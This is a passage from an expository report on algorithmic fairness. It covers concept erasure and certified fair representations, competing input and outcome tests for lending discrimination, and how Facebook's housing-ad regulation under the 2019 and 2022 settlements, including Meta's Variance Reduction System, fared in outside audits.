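Other methods are designed to stop nonlinear predictors in general from recovering an attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argue that earlier methods remained vulnerable because they didn't capture all the nonlinear dependencies between a representation and the attribute. Their method removes these dependencies gradually. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduces the number of dimensions, and the attribute becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer remain.

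Testing these methods still requires choosing which predictors to try. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports how well three kinds of predictor could identify an attribute that had been erased from representations of tweets. A neural network was right 52.9% of the time, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour method 57.3%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 50.1% of the time. An auditor who used only the neural network would have found the data just within the 53.75% limit, but either of the other two predictors would have exceeded it and voided the certificate. The most accurate of the three, nearest-neighbour prediction, is one of the oldest and simplest methods in machine learning, so trying only the most advanced predictor would not have been enough.

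### Guarantees against every predictor

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoided the search for the best predictor. Their encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same record, so a later model receives only the person's cell. No later predictor of age can do better than guessing, for each cell, the age group that has the larger share of its members there.

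For example, a tree might sort applicants into three cells:

| Cell | Share of older applicants | Share of younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 30% |

The best balanced accuracy is half the sum of the larger share in each row, (50% + 30% + 30%)/2 = 55%. The certificate then follows from a general bound:

$$\text{gap in selection rates} \le 2 \times \text{best balanced accuracy} - 1$$

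Here the gap can be at most 10 percentage points. A lender that approves only the applicants in cell C reaches this limit, because it approves 20% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones.

The auditor has to estimate the shares from a sample. Jovanović and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each share and use its unfavourable end, so the final bound holds with 95% confidence. The method needs no assumptions about the shape of the data or about which models people will train later. Earlier certificates either lacked one of these properties or relied on quantities that nobody could compute from a real dataset.

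On a health dataset with age as the protected attribute, one model trained on the cells had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 percentage points, below the certified limit of 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 other models on the same cells, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All stayed within the limit, although some of the models trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the first model.

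A limit of 39.1 points is valid but very loose. To guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8 for a lender that approves 30% of older applicants, the limit would have to be 7.5 points. This corresponds to the same balanced accuracy of 53.75%, since 2 × 0.5375 − 1 = 0.075. The bound also limits the difference between approval rates, not their ratio, so the problem with very selective lenders remains.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the user choose the maximum gap and the confidence level. The method proposes an encoder, trains an adversary to predict the attribute from the encoder's output, and measures the adversary's success on held-out data. If the gap might exceed the chosen limit, the method returns no encoder.

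They compared their method with six others, training each 20 times on different samples. The limits were as low as 4 percentage points, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. Their method stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs. Most of the others did not do so consistently, even when they had met the limit on validation data. FARE also kept the actual gaps small, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the user's limit.

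The tighter guarantee, from Luo and colleagues, depends on a stronger assumption. Their proof requires the best possible adversary, but in practice they use one that they trained. Their confidence level accounts for an unlucky sample but not for the possibility that this adversary is weaker than the best one. They avoid the mistake that Elazar and Goldberg exposed, which was to judge an encoder by an adversary trained jointly with it. But a better predictor could still void the certificate. FARE rules this out, though its bound is much looser.

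### The cost in accuracy

Removing information about an attribute usually also removes some information about the outcome. The size of the loss varies widely:

| Study | Prediction | Attribute removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 74% | 72% |
| Feldman and colleagues | Good or bad loan | Age | 72% | 50% |
| Elazar and Goldberg | Sentiment of a tweet | Race | 67.4% | 64.7% |
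| Elazar and Goldberg | Whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Elazar and Goldberg | Whether a tweet mentions a user | Age | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The first two rows give balanced accuracy after full repair, so the repaired German loan data were no better than chance for predicting which loans would be good. A lender can repair the data partially, moving each value only part of the way to the median, which gives better predictions but a lower selection-rate ratio. In the tweet experiments, race remained easiest to recover in the one task that lost no accuracy.

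Certification can also reduce accuracy. In tests by Jovanović and colleagues, sorting people into cells lowered it by up to 1.5 percentage points even at the settings that favoured accuracy most. On one medical prediction task, lowering the certified gap from 48 to 12 points reduced accuracy from 67.4% to 63.0%, and a certified gap of 12 points would still be too large for the lender that needs 7.5.

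In Menon and Williamson's general account, the accuracy lost by imposing fairness depends on how closely the probability of the outcome tracks the probability of belonging to the protected group. If the people most likely to repay are also the most likely to be young, any rule that equalises approval rates must turn away many good borrowers or accept many bad ones. If the two probabilities are largely unrelated, the lender can equalise the rates with little or no loss of accuracy. More capable encoders may help, since Akbari and colleagues found that their method preserved more useful information when the original representation separated different attributes better.

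*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that no fair representation can be both effective and harmless when new cases resemble the training data, assuming that ordinary training encodes only information relevant to predicting the outcome. A representation is effective if it removes sensitive information that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if it keeps all the relevant information.

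The result does not apply if new cases differ from the old ones, for example because past decisions were biased and the lender intends to judge future applicants differently. The accuracy figures above all compare predictions with the labels in existing data. Feldman and colleagues point out that if a model was accurate partly because it reproduced past discrimination, a lower score may be desirable.

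## Should a lender's inputs be approved one by one?

A certificate that bars every trace of a protected attribute would exclude income from most loan files, because average incomes differ between races and age groups. But income helps a lender judge whether a borrower can repay. The Input Accountability Test, which Bartlett and colleagues published in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2021, lets a lender use an input that reveals race, as long as it does so only through what it reveals about ability to repay. The lender checks each input separately and drops those that fail.

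*Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2020 draft by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, sets out the input test in full and criticises the outcome test that Gillis and Jann Spiess had proposed a year earlier. Gillis replied in 2022 that approving inputs cannot work for machine learning, and that the input test might leave lenders with almost no inputs to use.

### Height as a stand-in for strength

The test comes from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case. A prison system wanted strong guards but could not observe applicants' strength, so it set a minimum height and weight, which excluded many women. The Court accepted that the job might require strength, but rejected the rule because the prison system had not shown how height and weight related to the strength a guard needs.

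Bartlett and colleagues turn this reasoning into a calculation. The company starts by naming a legitimate target, which in hiring is a skill the job requires. In lending, they say, courts accept only creditworthiness. The company then takes its records of past employees or borrowers and splits each input into a part that the target predicts and a remainder, ε:

$$\text{height} = \alpha \times \text{strength} + \varepsilon$$

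If the remainder is correlated with sex, the company must stop using height. The calculation in effect compares men and women of equal strength. If the men are taller, a height rule penalises the women for something other than weakness.

In a small illustration, six men and six women apply to be guards. Four of the men and two of the women are strong enough. The prison could screen them by height or by muscle mass:

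| Result | Minimum height | Minimum muscle mass |
|---|---|---|
| Strong men rejected | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Strong women rejected | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Weak men accepted | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Weak women accepted | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

All the mistakes in the height column favour men. Bartlett and colleagues call muscle mass unbiased because using it wrongly accepts one man and one woman and wrongly rejects one man and one woman. The error rates are less even, since selecting on muscle mass excludes half of the strong women and a quarter of the strong men. It also gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.5, well below the traditional warning threshold of 0.8. A perfect strength exam would give the same ratio, because fewer of the women are strong enough.

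They also simulated a prison with 800 guards and 1,200 applicants. The simulated women were weaker than men on average, and shorter than men of equal strength. A minimum height of 5 feet 10 inches excluded 93% of the female applicants and 61% of the male ones. Some of that gap could come from strength, but among the guards, women were still 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet the height requirement after allowing for strength. The same calculation for muscle mass, which they simulated as strength plus random error, left a difference of about 1 point that could easily have been chance.

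### The case against judging outcomes

Bartlett and colleagues think courts would probably strike down rules that adjust an algorithm's results by race. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of a racial gap in the scores. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court found that the exam was related to the job and that discarding the results was disparate treatment. This precedent seems less likely to rule out an outcome test that a regulator runs before any borrower has received a price, because the lender could respond by choosing a different pricing rule for everyone.

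They also object that equalising one outcome can make another less equal. They cite a tool that Richard Berk and colleagues built to help judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Berk's team tuned it so that the defendants it cleared had the same rate of re-arrest for violent crime in each racial group. Minority defendants had a higher re-arrest rate overall, so the tool could meet this goal only by clearing more high-risk white defendants and holding more low-risk minority defendants. Bartlett and colleagues would rather make each decision unbiased and deal with unequal creditworthiness openly, through subsidised mortgages and similar programmes.

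They also reject accuracy as a defence. Suppose a job involves regularly lifting 40 pounds. A test requiring a single 70-pound lift predicts who can do the job with 90% accuracy, but most of the capable people it excludes are women. A 50-pound test is 85% accurate and doesn't exclude women disproportionately. An employer required to use the most accurate test would have to use the 70-pound one.

Gillis and Spiess argued that the role of any single input in a machine-learning model is hard to assess. They repeatedly trained a lasso, a type of regression that discards weak inputs, on different samples of the same loan data, and it kept different inputs each time. Bartlett and colleagues answer that a lender eventually has to use one model, and an inspector can test that model's inputs.

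### A simulated mortgage lender

Gillis built a hypothetical lender using real mortgage applications from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston survey covering 1990. The survey had more than 40 variables on each applicant's finances, employment, credit history and property. Gillis had to simulate the defaults, first estimating with a model which applications lenders would reject, then scaling the model's rejection rates to match published default rates. Gillis trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers and used it to predict default for another 2,000.

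Without race as an input, the forest still predicted a higher median risk for minority borrowers than for white borrowers. Gillis then removed the ten inputs most correlated with race. The gap narrowed but did not close, and part of the narrowing was because a forest with fewer inputs makes more similar predictions for everyone. Limiting the forest to a short list of traditional inputs, such as income, debt relative to income and the terms of the loan, also made its predictions more similar, as well as less accurate.

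Gillis also argues that people are bad at guessing which inputs are proxies, citing a finding that ordinary mortgage variables identified Black borrowers better than their postal areas did. But the printed scores are 0.79 for the mortgage variables and 0.86 for the postal areas. Unless the two figures were swapped, the postal areas did better, which supports the usual suspicion that they act as proxies.

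The gaps in predicted risk depend on the simulated defaults, but the evidence that age and marital status can be recovered doesn't, because Gillis predicted both from real columns. If loan officers in 1990 turned down minority applicants more readily than their finances justified, the simulated defaults would exaggerate the risk of lending to them. Gillis warns against treating any of the default figures as real-world observations.

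A gap that remains after race is removed from the inputs also doesn't prove that the forest used inferred race. In their 2019 simulation, Gillis and Spiess assumed that race had no direct effect on default, and much of the gap remained after they removed race from the inputs. The remaining gap must have come mostly from differences in income, debt and credit history. A comparison with a method like Pope and Sydnor's would show how much of the later gap was a proxy effect.

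The type of model probably affects how large the gap is more than whether it exists. Any model that gives weight to income will produce a gap if incomes differ between groups. A forest can use combinations of inputs that a linear regression misses, so deleting ten inputs may restrict it less. Gillis found that the forest's risk predictions covered a wider range than those of a simple regression. However, the regression had only four inputs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data.

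Extra data may help people lenders used to reject. Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than white Americans to have no usable credit record, and a lender restricted to traditional inputs will keep rejecting many of them. Gillis cites results that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published in 2019 about Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. Upstart produced these figures itself. They combine all applicants, so they are evidence of wider access to credit but not of a smaller racial gap.

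### When adding race narrows the gap

Gillis also gives an example in which a lender that knows borrowers' race produces a smaller gap than one that does not. The example uses invented data and an ordinary linear regression, not the Boston applications. Ability is equally common in both groups and reduces default, but lenders can see only who attended college, not who has ability, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants.

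For example, suppose the groups are the same size and half of each has high ability. Borrowers with high ability default 10% of the time and the rest 30%, so both groups have a default rate of 20%. All the high-ability white borrowers attended college, but only half of the high-ability minority borrowers did, and nobody else attended. A lender that sees only college attendance predicts a 10% risk for those who attended and 26% for those who did not. Its average prediction is 18% for white borrowers and 22% for minority borrowers.

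If the lender also knows each borrower's race, it can learn that not attending college is weaker evidence of low ability for minority borrowers. Among those who did not attend, its prediction falls to about 23% for minority borrowers and rises to 30% for white borrowers. The average prediction for each racial group, including those who attended, is then 20%, which is correct.

The accountability test would also detect the problem, because minority borrowers in this example attend college less often than white borrowers of equal ability. But its remedy is to drop college attendance, which is the only information the lender had. The gap would close because the lender would predict 20% for everyone. Using race would preserve that information, but Gillis doubts that it would be legal. It also wouldn't always help, because including a protected attribute that directly affects default is unlikely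 to narrow the gap.

Pope and Sydnor's method, which includes race in training and then gives everyone the average value for race, does not solve this kind of problem either. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a college that wants to admit students who will perform above average. Performance depends only on aptitude, which is equally distributed across races. Test scores depend equally on aptitude and family wealth, and white families are much richer.

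On those assumptions, a model trained on test scores alone would admit about 96% of white applicants and 4% of non-white applicants, although half of each group would perform well enough. Pope and Sydnor's method would admit exactly the same people, because it gives test scores more weight but leaves the cut-off score unchanged, so it still counts wealth as aptitude.

### Inputs that pass separately and fail together

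Testing inputs one at a time has the same weakness as deleting proxies one at a time. In the earlier example of online shopping and cheques, older applicants do both or neither, and younger applicants do exactly one. Suppose age affects default and the two habits do not. Each habit is equally common in both age groups, among people who repay and people who default, so neither leaves a remainder correlated with age, and both pass the test. But a decision tree given both can still charge applicants according to their age.

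Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are a difficulty and suggest repeating the test on mathematical functions of the inputs, but they leave the details for later work. An inspector who tested "both or neither" as a separate input would catch this pair. However, 40 variables form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and a purchase log would contain far more.

Large samples cause another problem, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. When Bartlett and colleagues repeated their prison simulation with 2 million guards, muscle mass, which they had designed to be unbiased, failed the test because of a chance difference of 0.13 percentage points. For such cases, they propose a second check that estimates how often the input would penalise a randomly chosen woman relative to a randomly chosen man. If the estimate is about 50%, the company can ignore the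 failure.

Judging an input on its own seems sensible if the lender uses only one, but risky if it uses thousands. A habit shared by 51% of older applicants and 49% of younger ones would identify an applicant's age group only 51% of the time, so an inspector might well ignore it. But 10,000 independent habits of this kind would together identify the age group about 98% of the time.

A lender could fix this by applying the same calculation to the model's final score, as if it were a single input, though this would already be a test of outcomes. The score reflects every combination the model has learned, so in the shopping example its remainder would be correlated with age and the score would fail.

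### When the target is biased

The accountability test treats the target as legitimate, so any bias in measuring the target also counts as legitimate. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of an algorithm from the health insurer UnitedHealth that helped hospitals direct care to the sickest patients. It measured illness by the cost of a patient's care. Because Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

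An extreme case shows why the test can miss this. Suppose a prison has no strength measurements, and a manager rates each guard's strength by how tall the guard looks. The ratings predict height almost perfectly, so hardly any variation in height is left over to correlate with sex. Height therefore passes the test, because the ratings have the same bias as height.

Less obvious versions are common. An employer may measure productivity by hours in the office, which undervalues women who do the same work in less time. Lenders see repayment only for the people they approved, so their records cannot show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

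Bartlett and colleagues recommend testing the target against another measure of the same thing. In their simulation, managers scored female guards unfairly. Comparing scores after allowing for muscle mass exposed the bias, because the women's were about 9 points lower than the men's. Researchers found the problem with the health algorithm similarly, using separate data on how ill the patients were. The method depends on having a second measure that doesn't share the bias of the first.

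Companies can also set the cut-off for a legitimate target too high. In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, applicants for the transit police had to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which few women could do. The authority admitted that officers would never have to do this at work. A federal appeals court ruled that a cut-off must reflect the minimum the job requires. An exam that measured fitness perfectly would pass the accountability test even if its cut-off were too high, so Bartlett and colleagues would check the cut-off separately.

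Lenders have a motive to choose the wrong target, because a model that finds borrowers who accept a high price without shopping around will increase profits. The legal target is creditworthiness, so inputs that mainly predict shopping habits ought to fail. In a separate study of online lenders, Bartlett and colleagues found that minority borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers with the same credit risk, and they think this practice may be the reason.

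Testing an input against an accurately recorded target can still give the wrong answer if the target is too crude. Suppose 60% of white borrowers and 40% of Black borrowers have high incomes, and the groups are the same size. High-income borrowers default 10% of the time and others 20%, regardless of race. Income then explains the whole racial difference in default, so a lender should be allowed to use it. But if the lender tests income against its record of who defaulted, 19.6 points of the 20-point racial gap in income remain in the part of income that default doesn't predict. Income fails the test badly because most low-income borrowers repay, so knowing whether someone defaulted reveals little about their income.

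Gillis suspects that even traditional credit inputs would fail the accountability test, and that lenders might have to stop setting individual prices. This example supports that suspicion when the target is a simple record of default.

The result changes if the lender tests income against each borrower's underlying risk, which is 10% or 20%. Income then leaves no remainder, so it passes. Bartlett and colleagues favour something like this, warning that a yes-or-no record of default measures creditworthiness poorly. They suggest estimating creditworthiness from cash flow or an economic model of repayment. But if the model that estimates risk relies on income, income is almost certain to pass. Gillis adds that nobody knows the true model of repayment. For example, research on small loans in developing countries suggests that borrowers may default less when they repay in public, because they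 care about their reputations.

### Choosing whom to compare

Gillis's outcome test avoids the need to approve inputs, but the regulator has to decide which borrowers are similarly situated. Suppose older borrowers pay an average interest rate of 6.8% and younger borrowers 6.4%. Older borrowers are more likely to have low incomes, and low-income borrowers pay more:

| Borrowers | Share of older group | Share of younger group | Rate for older group | Rate for younger group |
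|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60% | 40% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| High income | 40% | 60% | 6.2% | 6.0% |

The overall gap is 0.4 percentage points, but only 0.2 points between people with similar incomes. If the regulator tolerates gaps of up to 0.25 points, the lender passes only if the regulator compares borrowers with similar incomes.

Gillis notes that if the regulator matched borrowers on everything that predicts default, the lender would pass the test by definition. The regulator must therefore leave out age and marital status, which the law forbids lenders to consider even if they affect repayment. It is harder to decide whether to match on credit scores. Many scores leave out rent payments, so they can understate how reliable tenants are, and matching borrowers on such a score would hide the resulting gap in prices. A biased measure can thus mislead a regulator who tests outcomes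 as well as a lender who tests inputs.

A lender can still use inputs other than the characteristics the regulator chooses, provided those inputs don't create large price gaps between comparable borrowers. For example, it could use a record of rent paid on time to lend to people without credit scores. Choosing the characteristics is therefore different from drawing up a list of approved inputs, though the two may look much alike. The regulator can also repeat the comparison with different characteristics to see how much the result depends on that choice.

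Gillis leaves open which characteristics belong in the set because people disagree about what discrimination law is for and courts have given little guidance. Bartlett and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, since someone must also decide how large a gap to tolerate. Their own test relies on courts having already named creditworthiness as the target, but the lender or regulator must still decide how to measure it.

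Comparing a new model's prices with the lender's old ones avoids having to decide which borrowers are similarly situated. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in this direction in 2020, when it required Upstart to report its model's accuracy for each group and to compare the access to credit it provided with that of other models. But a lender whose old prices were discriminatory could pass by discriminating slightly less. Gillis therefore suggests using existing prices as the baseline when a technology is new, and raising the standard as better methods become common.

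## What happened when Facebook's housing ads were regulated first by inputs and then by outcomes?

Much of the evidence about lenders comes from simulations, but Facebook's housing ads went through both kinds of regulation in practice. A 2019 settlement removed age, gender and other profile fields from a tool that chose audiences for ads. A 2022 settlement ended that tool's use for housing ads and set a numerical target for who saw them.

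An ad on Facebook reaches people in two steps. The advertiser first chooses an audience, such as adults living near a particular city. Facebook's algorithms then decide which members of that audience see the ad. Either step can favour one group. An advertiser might leave women out of the audience, or Facebook might show the ad mostly to men because it predicts that men are more likely to click. The 2019 settlement changed the first step, and the 2022 settlement changed both.

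### Removing profile fields

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other organizations sued Facebook in March 2018 for letting landlords and real estate brokers exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. The settlement a year later changed several tools, including Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser gives this tool a source audience, which is a list of people such as its customers, and the tool finds other users who resemble them.

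For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook agreed that the tool would stop using age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, postcode and the "interested in" field. This was a fairly strict form of input certification because it removed likely proxies, such as postcodes, as well as protected attributes. Facebook called the restricted version Special Ad Audiences. Galen Sherwin, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, called the settlement "a huge deal" (Fortune, 2019).

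In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the restricted tool produced less skewed audiences. They used New York's public voter records to build source audiences of 10,000 people, with the share of men ranging from 0% to 100%. They gave each list to both tools and showed the same ad for Google's search engine to the two resulting audiences. They compared the results using Facebook's reports on the gender and age of the people who saw the ad.

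When the source audience was all women, the old tool produced an audience that was 96.1% female, and the restricted tool produced one that was 91.2% female. When the source audience was all men, the resulting audience was over 99% male with the old tool and over 95% male with the restricted one. The results for age were similar. Source audiences aged 18 to 24 led to an average age of 21.9 with both tools. Source audiences aged 65 or over led to averages between 57 and 63, and the restricted tool's results were slightly less extreme.

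This was a severe test because the women on the all-female list were a random sample of New York's female voters. They had little in common except their gender, their state and being registered to vote, so most other patterns the tool found in their online behaviour were likely to be proxies for gender. A real customer list would also reflect people's interests or incomes.

The researchers also tried a more realistic case, in which an employer looks for people similar to its staff. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", and Facebook matched these to 11,000 accounts. When they used these employees as the source audience, the restricted tool produced an audience for a job ad that was 88% male, compared with 54% when the source was a random set of Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the audience based on employees and 15% of the audience based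 on the random set.

Facebook does not report the race of people who see an ad, so Sapiezynski and colleagues needed another method. They uploaded lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters from North Carolina, then checked how much Facebook's estimate of an audience's size fell when they excluded each list. In one example, excluding the white voters reduced the estimate from 397,000 to 360,000. Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 81,000 people on the white list, so about 46% of them (37,000/81,000) were in the audience. The full results were:

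| Source audience | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Restricted | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Old | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Restricted | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this comparison, removing the profile fields did not narrow the racial gap. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 source audiences of each race, the restricted tool's skew was slightly smaller than the old tool's. Most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists, so the researchers call the results on race suggestive, not conclusive.

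They used the same method for political views. Given a list of Republicans, the old tool included 50.0% of Republican voters and 28.1% of Democrats, and the restricted tool included 47.0% and 25.0%. The gap was about 22 percentage points for both tools.

Sapiezynski and colleagues stress that they do not believe Facebook implemented the tool incorrectly or violated the settlement. Facebook had removed the fields it promised to remove, and an inspector checking the inputs would have correctly confirmed this. At the time, the federal housing department was proposing to accept a similar defence from companies accused of disparate impact.

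A perfectly balanced audience would not have solved the problem either, because Facebook still chose who in that audience saw each ad. The researchers ran ads for supermarket jobs and for jobs in artificial intelligence to the audience based on random Americans. Facebook's choices meant that the people who saw the supermarket ad were 72% female, while those who saw the artificial intelligence ad were 66% male.

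### Setting a target for outcomes

In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act, and they settled the same day. The department's press release, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, describes the suit as its first challenge to algorithmic bias under that law. The complaint covered advertisers' targeting options, the audience tool and the delivery algorithms. It alleged that Meta had designed algorithms that relied on protected characteristics (disparate treatment) and that the results differed between groups (disparate impact). Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act.

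The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) kept the existing limits on targeting and barred Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. Meta chose to drop the tool for job and credit ads too, as Cormican (2022) announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*. The agreement also required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System to make the people who saw a housing ad more similar to the audience the advertiser had chosen.

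Ending the audience tool was important because the new target compares the people who see an ad with the advertiser's chosen audience. If the tool had remained and produced a 91% female audience, Meta could have met the target perfectly by showing the ad to a group that was also 91% female. Meta still lets advertisers upload their own customer lists, which leaves a similar gap. A landlord whose past tenants are nearly all white can start with a nearly all-white audience.

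### How the Variance Reduction System works

Each time Facebook displays an ad counts as one impression. The system compares two shares of impressions for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads, of any kind, that Facebook showed to the chosen audience in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions for the particular housing ad. The variance, which is not the usual statistical quantity of that name, is half the sum of the differences:

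$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\,\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\,\right|$$

For example, an advertiser chooses an audience of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The women use Facebook more, and each saw an average of 60 ads in the past month, compared with 40 for each man. The eligible ratio is therefore 60% for women and 40% for men. The housing ad then receives 2,000 impressions, of which 1,500 go to women, so its delivery ratio is 75% for women and 25% for men:

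$$\frac{|0.60 - 0.75| + |0.40 - 0.25|}{2} = 0.15$$

Meta would have to move 300 impressions, 15% of the total, from women to men to reduce the variance to zero. The ad would meet a 10% limit once women's share fell to 70%, even though women are only half of the audience.

Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It does not ask for race, so it estimates race from surname and place of residence, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Meta's version uses postcodes, which the 2019 settlement had removed from the audience tool to keep race out of ad targeting. Measuring outcomes by race requires postcodes or similar data.

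The system changes who sees an ad by adjusting bids. Whenever Facebook has space for an ad, the eligible ads compete in an auction, where each ad's score depends on the advertiser's bid, how likely the user is to respond and the ad's quality. Facebook usually sets each bid within the advertiser's budget. If a housing ad has gone to too many women, the system can raise its bid for users who are likely to be men, which makes the ad more likely to win those auctions.

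The part of Meta's ad system that decides when to raise a bid receives an embedding, which is a list of numbers summarising the user, and the direction in which the ad's audience is currently skewed (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*). It does not receive the user's gender or race. Meta trained it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, and rewarded it when more impressions went to groups that had received too few.

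This can only work if the embedding reveals something about gender and race. Otherwise the system would raise bids for men and women equally often and could not correct the skew. Meta's remedy therefore depends on redundant encoding, which is also why the 2019 restrictions had so little effect. An inspector would find neither gender nor race among the inputs of the audience tool or the bid adjuster, although the first reproduced the skew and the second was built to reduce it.

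The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, published in January 2023, announced the targets. They set the percentage of housing ads that had to stay within each limit on variance:

| Size of ad | Within 5% by gender | Within 10% by gender | Within 5% by estimated race | Within 10% by estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 impressions | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |
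| At least 300 impressions | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's results every four months. It confirmed in its first two reports that Meta had met the standards, according to Austin (2023) in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turned the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure delivery by gender and half by race, with a budget of $20 per ad. They built their audiences from North Carolina voter records,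 choosing only Black voters in some areas and only white voters in others so that they could infer race from location.

The system reduced variance, mainly in the race tests. All 18 ads in those tests had a variance above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and 15 of them fell below 5%. Most ads in the gender tests were below 5% even without the system.

Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery ratios of the ads with the system on. This may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. But the estimates agreed with a separate check, since the average delivery ratio was 42% Black and about 43% of the uploaded voters whom Meta matched to accounts were Black. The reduction in racial variance therefore seems real. It was much larger than any change Sapiezynski and colleagues found after Facebook removed inputs,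 although the two studies tested different steps.

Meta could meet the target without showing housing ads to more people. The target is measured in impressions, so if the eligible ratio is even, showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. The target also allows levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. If an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, once each, and the eligible ratio is again even, Meta could eliminate the variance by showing it to 200 fewer women, without showing it to any more men.

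The researchers found signs of levelling down in practice. They expected the hair-product ad to go mostly to Black women without the system. In four of the ad's six paired tests, turning the system on reduced the number of people reached in both groups they compared.

Across all 36 pairs, the system reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Advertisers could not see this increase because Meta does not tell them how the system changes their bids. The two ads in each pair went to different sets of voters to keep the ads from competing with each other. Differences in competition from other advertisers may therefore explain some individual results, but they are less likely to explain a pattern across most of the pairs.

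Another weakness is that the target counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. To estimate the effect, Imana and colleagues used a sample of about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. This shows what the settlement allowed rather than what Meta did, and it assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ones.

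The target also covers only gender and estimated race, although the complaint had alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide from the civil rights group Upturn, points out that the target misses discrimination against combinations of groups. For example, an ad shown equally to white women and Black men, but to no Black women or white men, could have zero variance for both gender and race. Input rules have an advantage here, because the limits on targeting options apply to religion and disability without anyone having to measure them.

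### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, then compared the results with the targets. It ran no test ads and received no information on costs. Meta had also added an undisclosed amount of random noise to some of the figures to protect users' privacy, so a discrepancy might have been hard to interpret.

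The U.S. Department of Justice's agreement allowed the reviewer to request any further information it needed to verify that Facebook had met the targets, and the court could settle disputes. But the targets did not mention cost or the number of people reached, so it would have been hard to argue that the reviewer needed those figures. A more independent reviewer using the same targets might also have missed the problems Imana and colleagues found.

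Legal targets still seem to have made a difference. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, but the settlement set no targets for them. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without any label. They tested only one ad this way, on three audiences, but variance remained above 10% for both job and credit ads.

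### Splitting the budget

As a simpler alternative to running one $20 ad with the system on, Imana and colleagues ran four $5 ads aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, which used the same six types of ad, splitting the budget reached more people in each group and cost less per person. The researchers give no average for the improvement, and they caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. The results suggest that at least some of the extra cost came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of reducing variance.

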